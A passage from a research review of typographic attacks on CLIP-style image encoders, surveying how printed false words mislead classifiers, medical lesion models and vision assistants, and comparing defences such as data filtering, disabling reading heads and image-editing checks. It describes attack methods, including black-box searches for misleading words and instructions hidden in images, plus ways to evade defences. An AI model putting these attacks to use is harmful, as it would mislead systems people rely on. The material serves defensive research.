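|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.4% | 56.3% | 71.1% |
| No text in the images | 13.7% | 31.8% | 71.2% |
| Text in every image, never repeated in the caption | 14.0% | 38.1% | 71.1% |
| Text in every image | 19.1% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Text in every image, at least half the caption repeats it | 19.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% |

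A model trained on images that all contained text, with captions that never repeated it, read little better than a model trained on images without text. Models trained on captions therefore learn to read mostly from captions that repeat the words in the image. This is evidence that the ability comes from the data, specifically from the pairing of image and caption, which only an objective that uses captions can exploit.

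The comparison is imperfect. Captions repeat large text more often than small text, so the sample without repetition probably contained more small print and watermarks. All the versions also answered questions about text poorly, and the further training may have taught each of them to read a little.

### Taking the text out of the training images

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested how removing or blurring text in CLIP's training images affects typographic attacks. They started with 1.1 billion image–caption pairs and used a text detector to find the roughly 40% of images that contained text. They trained one CLIP model on all the pairs, one on the 0.7 billion without detected text, and one on a random 0.7 billion. They trained another on all the pairs, with the text blurred until a person could not read it. Every model trained for the same number of steps with the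 same batch size, and processed about 11 billion pairs, counting repeats.

The attack printed a wrong category name at a random position on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The wrong name was the category that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | With a false word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 68.4% | 31.7% | 36.7 |
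| ViT-B/16 | All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% | 32.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Random 0.7 billion | 75.1% | 40.9% | 34.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.7 billion without text | 76.3% | 74.6% | 1.7 |

This is the best evidence that the data determines how vulnerable a caption-matching encoder is. The two models trained on 0.7 billion pairs share their objective, architecture, training length and dataset size. A false word lowers one model's score by 32.5 points but the other's by 2, so caption matching by itself does not make a model vulnerable.

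Weaker training cannot explain the result either, because the model trained without text is also more accurate on ordinary photographs at both sizes. Undertraining may still protect some models, such as the least-trained encoders in SCAM, but an encoder can resist false labels without being weak.

The absolute figures may overstate the usual effect of a false word, because Cao and colleagues chose easily confused categories, and a word works best when the image is already close to the category it names. That would not explain the gap between their models, which were all tested on the same images. Their filter also removed images and captions together, so the experiment can't show whether the other models learned to read from the images or the captions. The BLIP results suggest it was mainly the captions.

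Blurring helped much less than filtering, perhaps because the detector misses some words. If it finds nine of the ten words on a poster, filtering discards the whole image, but blurring leaves one legible word that the caption may repeat. If missed words explain the difference, a small amount of leftover text is enough to teach a model to read. Cao and colleagues accept that their filtered model may be unable to read, and suggest using a separate program for reading.

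Lin and colleagues trained a similar model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text. They measured reading by drawing single words on blank backgrounds and averaging the similarity between each picture and its word. Their model scored 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It was less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet (52.6% against 63.3%), but more accurate than two models trained on unfiltered web data, which scored higher on reading:

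| Model | ImageNet | Similarity of drawn word and typed word |
|---|---|---|
| 107 million pairs without text | 52.6% | 0.163 |
| 128 million unfiltered pairs | 17.6% | 0.268 |
| 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs | 45.9% | 0.338 |

These results are also evidence against weaker training as the explanation. They are less convincing than the attack results, because similarity scales differ between models and the researchers did not report how similar each drawn word was to the wrong words.

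### Filtering for accuracy

Removing every image that contains text also throws away useful pictures, such as the wine bottle. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to keep them. It covers the text in each image, uses CLIP to measure how well the covered image matches the caption, and discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The new model then trains on the original images. Starting from 64 million LAION pairs, this raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5% with the same amount of training. Removing pairs whose captions repeat printed text instead raised it to 29.1%. Starting from 128 million unfiltered web pairs, T-MARS raised a model's accuracy from 17.6% to 33.0%.

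Maini and colleagues did not test T-MARS models against false labels, and there is little reason to expect the models to resist them. The researchers had sorted 500 pairs by hand. T-MARS discarded 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption, but kept 46 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched it. Those 46 made up about 18% of the pairs it kept. They show an object alongside words from the caption, so they may be especially good at teaching a model to connect the two. T-MARS could therefore improve accuracy and still leave most of the vulnerability in place.

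The researchers also measured how different kinds of image-caption pairs affect accuracy by adding them to a set of 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs. Photographs of the captioned object improved accuracy by similar amounts whether they contained matching text, unrelated text or no text. Pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption lowered accuracy as much as mislabelled pairs did. But the researchers made these pairs by printing captions on unrelated pictures, which trains a model to ignore the rest of the picture whenever it contains text. Images that naturally contain text, such as book covers, may do less harm.

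### Self-supervision on CLIP's kind of images

If a model needs captions to learn to read text in images, a self-supervised model should read badly even when it trains on the same images as CLIP. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using 2 billion image-caption pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's dataset. They trained CLIP on the images and captions, and trained encoders with DINOv2's method on the images alone. They then connected each encoder to Llama 3 8B and trained the language model to answer questions about images while keeping the encoder fixed.

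Of the four tests that involve reading text, charts or documents, OCRBench is the most useful for comparing encoders here. On TextVQA, another of the four, an encoder trained only on ImageNet already scores 45% and the best web-trained one scores 57%, so the language model must get many answers right with little help from the encoder.

| Encoder | Parameters | Images seen in training | OCRBench | Average of four reading tests |
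|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 method, ImageNet | 1 billion | 0.4 billion | 4.9 | 20.3 |
| DINOv2 method, web images | 1 billion | 2 billion | 9.4 | 23.3 |
| CLIP, same web images | 1 billion | 2 billion | 34.6 | 36.5 |
| DINOv2 method, web images | 7 billion | 2 billion | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| CLIP, same web images | 7 billion | 2 billion | 32.1 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 method, web images | 7 billion | 8 billion | 36.4 | 39.4 |

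Self-supervised encoders can therefore supply what a language model needs to read text in images, without training on captions. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that the objective creates the ability, but the objective still greatly affects how easily a model acquires it. With a billion parameters and the same images, CLIP scored 34.6 on OCRBench and the self-supervised encoder scored 9.4. CLIP did not improve when scaled to 7 billion parameters. The self-supervised encoder needed both that larger size and four times as many images to catch up, and its training also used more compute per image.

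The training images had an equally clear effect. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to select the roughly half of the images that contained readable text, then trained a 2-billion-parameter self-supervised encoder on them. It scored 27.3 on OCRBench, compared with 15.6 for a self-supervised encoder trained on all the images and 32.9 for CLIP. Both self-supervised encoders saw 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the difference between them comes from what the images contained. The theory predicted this kind of improvement.

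A stricter selection kept only charts, tables and documents, 1.3% of the images. The encoder trained on these averaged 40.4 on the four reading tests, ahead of CLIP's 36.1. The researchers conclude that selecting data can beat language supervision. Much of that lead comes from questions about charts, where the encoder scored 47.5 and CLIP scored 32.8. On OCRBench it scored 29.4, still below CLIP. Training on charts seems to have improved the encoder's chart reading more than its general reading ability.

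A billion-parameter encoder trained on the same images with another self-supervised method, restoring hidden patches, scored 16.4 on OCRBench, compared with 9.4 for DINOv2's method. It did worse on most other kinds of question. To predict missing pixels, an encoder has to keep the shapes of letters, whether or not it associates them with anything.

That distinction limits what these tests can prove about attacks. The language model may be turning letter shapes into words, as GPT-J turned features from a self-supervised encoder into nouns in the experiments by Schwettmann and colleagues. A good reading score shows that the embeddings contain information about the letters, but not that the encoder represents a picture of the word "mug" as similar to a photograph of a mug.

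Self-supervision might still produce that connection from web images. If a picture shows a mug beside the word "mug", one crop may contain the object and another the word, and the encoder can lower its loss by matching them. Such pictures could be common, since about 19% of the pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted contained both text and other visual features that matched the caption. Fan and colleagues also found that when their encoders trained on more web images, they arranged images more like language models arrange the corresponding captions. But they measured this on Wikipedia images in general, not on pictures of words.

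### Captions and crops on the same images

Earlier experiments compared captions with crops at a much smaller scale. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same images, with the same image-encoder architecture and distortions. Some differences remained, including CLIP's separate text encoder and its comparison of each image with half as many wrong candidates. The researchers then trained linear probes on a dozen other image datasets and averaged the accuracy.

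Whether CLIP or SimCLR scored higher depended on the captions. On 120,000 COCO images, for which people wrote captions following detailed instructions, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. With five captions per image instead of one, CLIP reached 61.3%. On 100,000 Flickr photographs with their original titles as captions, SimCLR averaged 55.5% and CLIP 34.7%.

Replacing the Flickr titles with captions generated by BLIP then raised CLIP's average to 54.8%, with the same images, loss and architecture. With ten generated captions per image, it reached 59.1%, ahead of SimCLR. The new captions alone made a difference of 20 points, much larger than most differences between objectives, so "trained with caption matching" is an incomplete description of a model. A Flickr title like "Monday again" doesn't mention the mug in the photograph, so matching the two does little to train an encoder to represent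 the mug.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, with enough data, CLIP outperformed SimCLR on all three of their datasets, and extra images did not let SimCLR catch up. They suggest that captions can help more than any number of extra images. Later results from Fan and colleagues show that this does not hold for self-supervision in general. Santurkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and at most 2 million images, while the encoders that later matched CLIP had billions of parameters and were trained on billions of images.

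Neither of these comparisons covers the images that confuse ordinary classifiers, such as sketches. CLIP loses much less accuracy on them, and many people credited its captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this explanation. More accurate models tend to do better on unusual images too, so they measured how far a model $f$ exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

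$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the unusual images, and $\beta$ is the relationship between the two for standard ImageNet models. Standard models lose about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, while CLIP loses about 6.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with their labels. The caption-trained model was no more robust than the label-trained one. Initializing the caption-trained model with OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its robustness.

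Changing the images had a large effect. The researchers trained an encoder with SimCLR on 15 million Flickr photographs, then taught it to classify using 1.7 million images whose captions contained an ImageNet category name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual images, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% that CLIP reached when trained on the same collection. Language played a small part, since the labels came from captions, but matching images to full sentences added little. Contrastive models trained on ImageNet alone were not robust either.

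Fang and colleagues did not test false labels, so we can't conclude anything about them from this result. But two of their test sets consist of sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet objects, which supports the idea that multimodal neurons respond to drawings because of CLIP's training images. The same neurons could still respond to written words because of the captions.

### Planted shortcuts

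Researchers can control exactly which features are useful in training by adding an artificial cue to the images. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues copied a small handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each ImageNet photograph, so that different crops would share it. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, SimCLR got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels was almost unaffected.

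The result was the same with two digits of different sizes on an empty background. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other grew from 20 to 80. At one temperature setting, a probe on SimCLR's embeddings identified the small digit 98.7% of the time when both were 20 pixels wide. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 20.3%, little better than the 16.5% from an untrained network. A model trained with labels stayed at about 99%. Lowering SimCLR's temperature helped, but its accuracy still fell to 39.9%.

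Each comparison used the same images, so the difference must come from how the models were trained. This is the clearest evidence that an objective can determine which features a model keeps. It does not show that classification prevents models from learning shortcuts, because the digits on the photographs gave no information about the labels, unlike the Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's carton images.

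Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, ran the equivalent experiment for caption matching. They added an easily recognised but meaningless identifier to both the image and its captions, an artificial version of a caption that repeats text printed in the image. They fine-tuned CLIP on the altered pairs and also trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models mainly learned to match the identifiers and neglected much of what the captions described. Two methods for discouraging shortcuts improved the results, but neither restored the performance the models reached without identifiers.

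These experiments suggest that real captions that repeat printed words are so effective at teaching a model to read because the words are an easy cue shared by image and caption, and such a cue can displace harder ones. The objective determines which cues count as shared, but whether printed words are among them depends on the data. But the artificial cues are more regular than anything on the web, so the experiments can't show how much printed words displace objects as cues in an ordinary CLIP model.

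### Reading and naming

None of these experiments tests whether caption matching causes a model to connect a written word with the thing it names. Cao and colleagues attacked only caption-matching models. Fan and colleagues compared objectives but did not use false labels. In the planted-shortcut experiments, the digits and identifiers were unrelated to the objects in the pictures.

The encoders that Fan and colleagues trained would suit the missing linear-probe test of false labels better than the public versions of CLIP and DINOv2, because Fan's encoders were all trained on the same images. Researchers could also choose two with similar reading scores, such as the 7-billion-parameter self-supervised encoder that saw 8 billion images and the CLIP model of the same size. If false labels then misled only CLIP's probe, the training images and a difference in reading ability would be unlikely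 explanations. If false labels misled both probes, replacing CLIP with a self-supervised encoder that reads equally well would offer little protection.

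## Removing the ability to read from a trained encoder

Most companies that use CLIP download it already trained, so they cannot filter the text out of its training images. They can still alter the finished encoder or change how they use it. Several groups have looked for the parts of CLIP that process written words and switched them off. If reading depends on a few components, and the model recognises objects just as well without them, developers can undo at least one effect of caption matching after training.

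### Where the word enters

*Dyslexify* took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and printed the name of a wrong category at a random position on each photograph. It then trained two linear probes at every layer of five OpenCLIP models, one to name the object and the other to name the printed word. Both probes received only the class token.

The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly through the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, reaching more than 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Accuracy tended to rise after each layer's attention heads and fall after its other part, a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention heads can copy a word from the picture into the class token, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

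They added text to 10,000 photographs, always in the bottom two rows of patches, and measured how much of the class token's attention went to it. Let $a_{h,t}(x)$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$ in head $h$, and let $W$ be the patches that contain text. The head's score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in W}a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}a_{h,t}(x)}$$

In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain them. A high score does not prove that a head reads text, because a head that attends mostly to the bottom of every picture would also score high.

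### Choosing which heads to switch off

The next step ranks all heads by score and tries switching them off in that order, keeping each change only if it raises accuracy on the photographs with false words. It stops when a change would bring the total drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs to one percentage point or more, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help. Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, but the head still passes information between patches.

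| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs, before and after | False word, before | False word, after | False word, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
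| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The chosen heads make up at most 10.1% of all heads, and switching them off raises accuracy by 17 to 22 points. On three sets of real photographs with false labels, the gains range from 9 to 31 points. The selection used only printed words, so these gains show that the heads also carry information about words that look quite different.

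In each head, the class token's attention weights add up to one, so the more it attends to itself, the less it attends to the patches. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ in the chosen heads and rescaled its attention to the patches to fit. False words misled the model less as $\alpha$ rose and more as it fell. This is good evidence that these heads carry information about the word to the class token, because the researchers changed nothing else.

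The heads seem to make a similar adjustment by themselves. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head paid more attention to the patches when a picture contained added text. It also did so for a separate group of ordinary photographs, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

The last column of the table shows a much simpler defence, which finds the text with a separate text-recognition program and blurs it. Blurring did better than switching off heads in all five models, by almost 11 points in ViT-G, and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. However, the program has to run on every image, whereas switching off the heads is done once and adds no work afterwards. The test also favoured blurring because the false words were in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, and a text-recognition program might miss handwritten words more often.

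### A skin-lesion model

*Dyslexify* also tests the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers adapted to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The test uses images with false diagnoses printed on them and a new set of heads chosen using lesion photographs.

| Test set | Unaltered images | False diagnosis printed | After switching off heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (benign or malignant) | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
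| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k (eight diagnoses) | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k (seven diagnoses) | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The method recovered 88% of the lost accuracy on the melanoma set but only 31% on HAM10k. On unaltered images, the repaired model did slightly worse on ISIC2019 and better on the other three sets, including by 4.5 points on HAM10k. The model was poor at telling many diagnoses apart even without an attack, so the results for the last two sets are weak evidence about clinical use. The results for the first two are more worrying, because the model was fairly accurate on them and a printed word lowered its accuracy by about 22 points.

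### Earlier repairs

Researchers had tried to repair CLIP before anyone identified these heads. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, compared three methods on the same small model, ViT-B/32. Materzyńska and colleagues had trained a linear projection that transforms CLIP's embeddings to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. PAINT, by Ilharco and colleagues, retrains the image encoder on attacked pictures and then mixes the old and new weights:

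$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

Azuma and Matsui used $\alpha=0.35$. Their own method, Defense-Prefix, keeps both encoders fixed and learns a single artificial word, which it inserts before each category name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". One term in the loss trains this word so that CLIP classifies attacked pictures correctly, and a second penalises any change in CLIP's predictions for ordinary pictures.

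| Method | Ordinary pictures | Printed false words | Real photographs with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12 points, which is too much for most uses. PAINT did best on printed words, which resemble its training pictures, but improved less on real labels. Defense-Prefix is the most informative of the three about what CLIP represents, because it leaves the image embedding unchanged yet raises accuracy on real photographs by almost 18 points. Information about the object must therefore still be in the embedding, as Cheng and colleagues also found when they gave CLIP fuller captions to choose from. Unlike those captions, Defense-Prefix doesn't require anyone to write the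 attack word into the options.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed features instead of heads. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on CLIP's last layer and selected those that were more active when a picture contained a false word, along with others that pointed in similar directions. Setting these 495 features to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On Materzyńska's photographs, it raised accuracy from 54% to 79%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix and 88% for both together. The two methods are easy to combine because one changes the image side and the other the text side. On PAINT's photographs, Joseph and colleagues report 67% accuracy, compared with 66% for Defense-Prefix, but that set has only 110 images, so the difference is about one photograph.

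### Finding the heads without labels

*Dyslexify* needs thousands of labelled photographs to check each head. Two papers from one group at the University of Virginia find similar heads by looking at what a head passes on, as well as where it attends. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, add text to the edges of 1,280 unlabelled images. For one head, let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to patch $j$, $s_j$ the raw score that determines this attention, and $v_j$ the information the patch would contribute. The head's output is $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$. They choose a random direction $u$ and calculate how much more of $u$ the output would contain if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$:

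$$\frac{\partial (o\cdot u)}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(v_j-o)\cdot u$$

For each of many random directions, the method keeps the positive values and compares their average over the text patches with their average elsewhere. A head counts as a reading head if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer. The search covers only the last fifth of the network and takes under a minute per model.

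Liu and colleagues explain the method as a lottery in which a few random directions happen to match the concept of text. A short calculation suggests a simpler explanation. If the $d$ entries of $u$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$, the average positive value for patch $j$ is

$$\frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

So the random directions mostly measure a combination of how much the class token attends to a patch and how far that patch's information differs from the head's overall output. No direction has to match anything in particular. This would also explain why the results hardly depend on the random seed. On each of the four test sets, the smallest model's accuracy was the same to a tenth of a point across four seeds.

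Making the class token attend only to itself in these heads raised accuracy by 8 to 36 points, depending on the model and test set. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about half a point on average. The threshold for selecting heads matters only when it is strict. In ViT-H, selecting 24 or 15 heads gave about 76% accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attacked photographs, while selecting only four gave 66.5%.

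The group's November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaces the random directions with learned features. It trains a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head. It scores heads in two ways. The text score uses the same gradient as before. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding, between the images that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because it responds to images as varied as book covers, bottles and watermarks.

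The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Materzyńska's photographs, where accuracy went from 39.4% to 86.2%. That set has fewer than 200 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 to 54 points. Averages over five models give a better idea of the usual effect:

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Photographs edited to include a false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
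| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity score, only when active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| Text score, only when active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

The group ran the older methods itself. *Dyslexify* reports a higher average on RTA-100, 68.5%, which cuts the new methods' lead to one or two points.

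As a control, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each as large as the set chosen by clarity score. On average, switching off a random set changed accuracy on attacked photographs by between −5 and +8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 4 to 12 points. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model.

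### Acting only when the heads are active

Switching heads off permanently also affects pictures that contain no text. The average loss with the clarity score was one point, but in the largest model it was 3.3. The last two rows of the table show a version that decides for each image. It measures the size of head $h$'s contribution to the class token,

$$\varphi_h(x)=\Big\lVert \sum_t a_t\,v_t\,W_h\Big\rVert$$

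where $W_h$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into a change to the class token. If $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of this size on ordinary images, the method switches the head off only when

$$\frac{\varphi_h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}>\theta$$

In the largest model, the loss on ordinary photographs fell from 3.3 points to 0.4, but the gain on most of the attacked ones was somewhat smaller.

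The method depends on labelled data more than its name suggests, because the researchers chose $\theta$ by measuring accuracy on attacked photographs with known objects. The gate also responds to unusual activity in a head, and a genuine street sign could activate the same heads as a false label. The gate therefore mainly protects pictures without text and does little to preserve the model's ability to read useful text.

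### Assistants

These repairs help vision-language assistants much less. Many assistants have no class token and pass all the patches to the language model, so Liu and colleagues set the chosen heads' entire output to zero. Across seven assistants, this raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which answers about 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 50% on the mildest attacked ones.

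Even that gain may have little to do with reading. The November study found that switching off random heads in the same assistant helped as much as switching off the chosen ones on the easy and medium attacks, and slightly less on the hard ones. In InternVL3.5, switching off the chosen heads had almost no effect. Patches that cover a word already contain its letter shapes before any head acts on them, and the language model may be able to put those shapes together.

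*QuISE* (2026) avoids the problem by changing the image instead of the model, so it also works on assistants whose internals are secret. The assistant first lists the text in the image and picks out anything that might affect its answer. The defence then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different words unrelated to the question or the image. It accepts a new answer only if the assistant gives the same one for both copies, and otherwise keeps the original.

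The researchers chose replacement over blurring after testing two assistants on 600 attacked images. Changes to the text's appearance, such as a new font or a partial blur, raised accuracy from 57% to 65%. Edits that changed or removed the text's meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% for clean images. Across four assistants, *QuISE* corrected 68–75% of the errors that attacks caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 72.7% to 85.8%.

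The method lowers the model's score when the answer really is written in the picture. On two sets of such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score. It would have kept only 40% with one edited copy instead of two, so requiring both answers to agree prevents much of the loss. The method also needs several calls to the assistant for every question.

### Remaining errors and attackers who adapt

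No repair restores CLIP's accuracy on attacked pictures to its level on unattacked ones, and an attacker who can try several labels needs only one to work. After the intervention by Liu and colleagues, the five models still chose the written word in 13–23% of the RTA-100 photographs, down from 31–46%.

None of the studies of reading heads tested an attacker who knows about the defence. *Dyslexify* calls such a test infeasible because typographic attacks cannot be optimised with gradients. That is a weak reason, since attackers can try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work. Qraitem and colleagues found effective logos and misspellings that way, using only the model's answers. According to the November study, heavily warped text, very faint text and attacks that work through heads it left on could plausibly get around its defence.

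The loss of reading ability is large, and accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal it. *Dyslexify* tested CLIP on matching pictures of single words to a short list of candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B, but only from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H. A repaired ViT-B would be a poor choice for sorting products by brand. The repaired ViT-H still recognises about half the words, so it has kept much of the ability that the method was supposed to remove. The two later papers do not measure this loss.

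### Whether the training choice is reversible

Developers can reverse much of the effect for one output, the class token. A tenth or fewer of the attention heads carry most of the misleading information, and CLIP recognises objects almost as well without them. So although caption matching rewards reading, it does not make object recognition depend on reading.

The encoder has still learned to read. Its patches contain the words, its text encoder is unchanged, and anyone with the original weights can turn the heads back on. The repair is also less complete than training on images without text. In *Dyslexify*'s test, the repaired ViT-B still lost about 8 points when shown a false word, while a model of similar size that Cao and colleagues trained on filtered images lost 2. The two tests used different categories and words, so the comparison is rough. These repairs also don't target CLIP's other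 weaknesses, such as planted triggers or the links between faces and names.

The heads seem to detect writing in general. When the November study replaced real words with scrambled letters, the text score ranked the heads in almost the same order for ViT-B (correlation 0.98) and in a similar order for ViT-H (0.79). Many features inside the heads do distinguish one word from another, but the link between the word "mug" and photographs of mugs could form elsewhere, perhaps in later layers. Switching off the heads would then block the word before it got there. A successful repair therefore does not show where CLIP connects words with things, or that caption matching created the connection.

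In one check, the November study's researchers printed words from a list of only five on the images they used for the clarity score. In ViT-B, the correlation between a head's score and its real effect on attacked pictures fell from 0.61 to 0.17, apparently because pictures that share a printed word lie close together in CLIP's embedding whatever else they show. When the researchers used DINOv2 to measure similarity between the same images, the correlation did not fall (0.52 without words and 0.59 with them). A shared word therefore seems to draw pictures together much more in CLIP than in DINOv2. This evidence about the training objective is indirect, and the two models also differ in their training images.

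A more direct test would be easy to run because the random-direction method needs no labels, captions or text encoder. Researchers could apply it to the self-supervised encoders that Fan and colleagues trained on images like CLIP's. If those encoders also have heads that pick out writing, such heads can form without captions. Researchers could then switch them off during the missing linear-probe test to see whether they can cause errors in a model that never trained on captions.

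## Whether choosing an objective is a safety decision

Developers can switch off much of CLIP's ability to read text in images after training, so they might reasonably choose an objective for accuracy and cost and deal with security later. Whether they should depends on what counts as a safety decision. Here that means a design choice that foreseeably changes the chance or severity of harm, and that others can demand a justification for. A model's random initial weights also affect its weaknesses, but nobody can foresee how, so asking a developer to justify them makes no sense.

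The expected harm from using an encoder $e$ in a product is roughly

$$H(e)=\sum_k a_k\,s_k(e)\,h_k$$

where $a_k$ is how often attack $k$ happens, $s_k(e)$ is the chance that it succeeds against the finished product, and $h_k$ is the harm if it does. The training objective mainly affects $s_k$. If an app that sorts holiday photos mistakes a mug for a taxi, $h_k$ is close to zero and the objective hardly matters. The same mistake rate in a hospital could matter a great deal. The answer can therefore differ between products, and the company that trains a public encoder usually doesn't know which products will use it.

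### Shared weaknesses and later fixes

That uncertainty is a major reason to treat the choice of objective as a safety decision. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models. It adds that organisations can often audit open-source software for hidden faults but may be unable to do the same with a model's weights. When many products use the same encoder, its weaknesses reach people who had no say in how it was trained.

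Developers can also foresee some of these weaknesses and the harm they could cause before training, though not the size of each effect. They can expect a caption-matching model trained on ordinary web data to learn to read text in images, to connect faces with names, and to be vulnerable to anyone who posts images with misleading captions.

The most serious objection to treating the choice of objective as a safety decision is that the data can matter as much as the objective. Cao and colleagues removed most of the effect of a false word by leaving images with text out of the training data. So we can't predict much about how a model will respond to a false label just from knowing that it was trained with caption matching. But this only widens the safety decision, because a developer who chooses caption matching also has to decide what to do about captions that repeat printed text, and can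 take responsibility for both choices.

Later stages of a product can also correct an encoder's errors. LLaVA resisted handwritten words much better when it had a larger language model, even with the same OpenAI encoder. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with at most 8% of harmful instructions inside images and Mistral-Large-3 with up to 75%, though differences in the encoders could explain some of that gap. These corrections make the choice of objective matter less for safety, but only if the product team knows about the weakness and tests the whole system. In the one direct test, a more robust encoder did not make the assistant built on it more robust.

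Changing the objective may also replace one weakness with another. Strong pixel changes defeat DINOv2 as thoroughly as they defeat CLIP, and CLIP models hardened against pixel changes did worse on misleading words. Whether changing the objective is worthwhile depends on what attackers actually do. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers found 100 deliberate attempts at evasion among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimising anything. This is one detector in one industry, but it suggests that attacks anyone can carry out, such as writing a word on a sticker, deserve more weight than they get in the research literature.

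No one has published a trial of false labels on a DINO-type encoder, so a company can justify avoiding captions as a precaution but can't yet cite a measured benefit.

### How free the choice is

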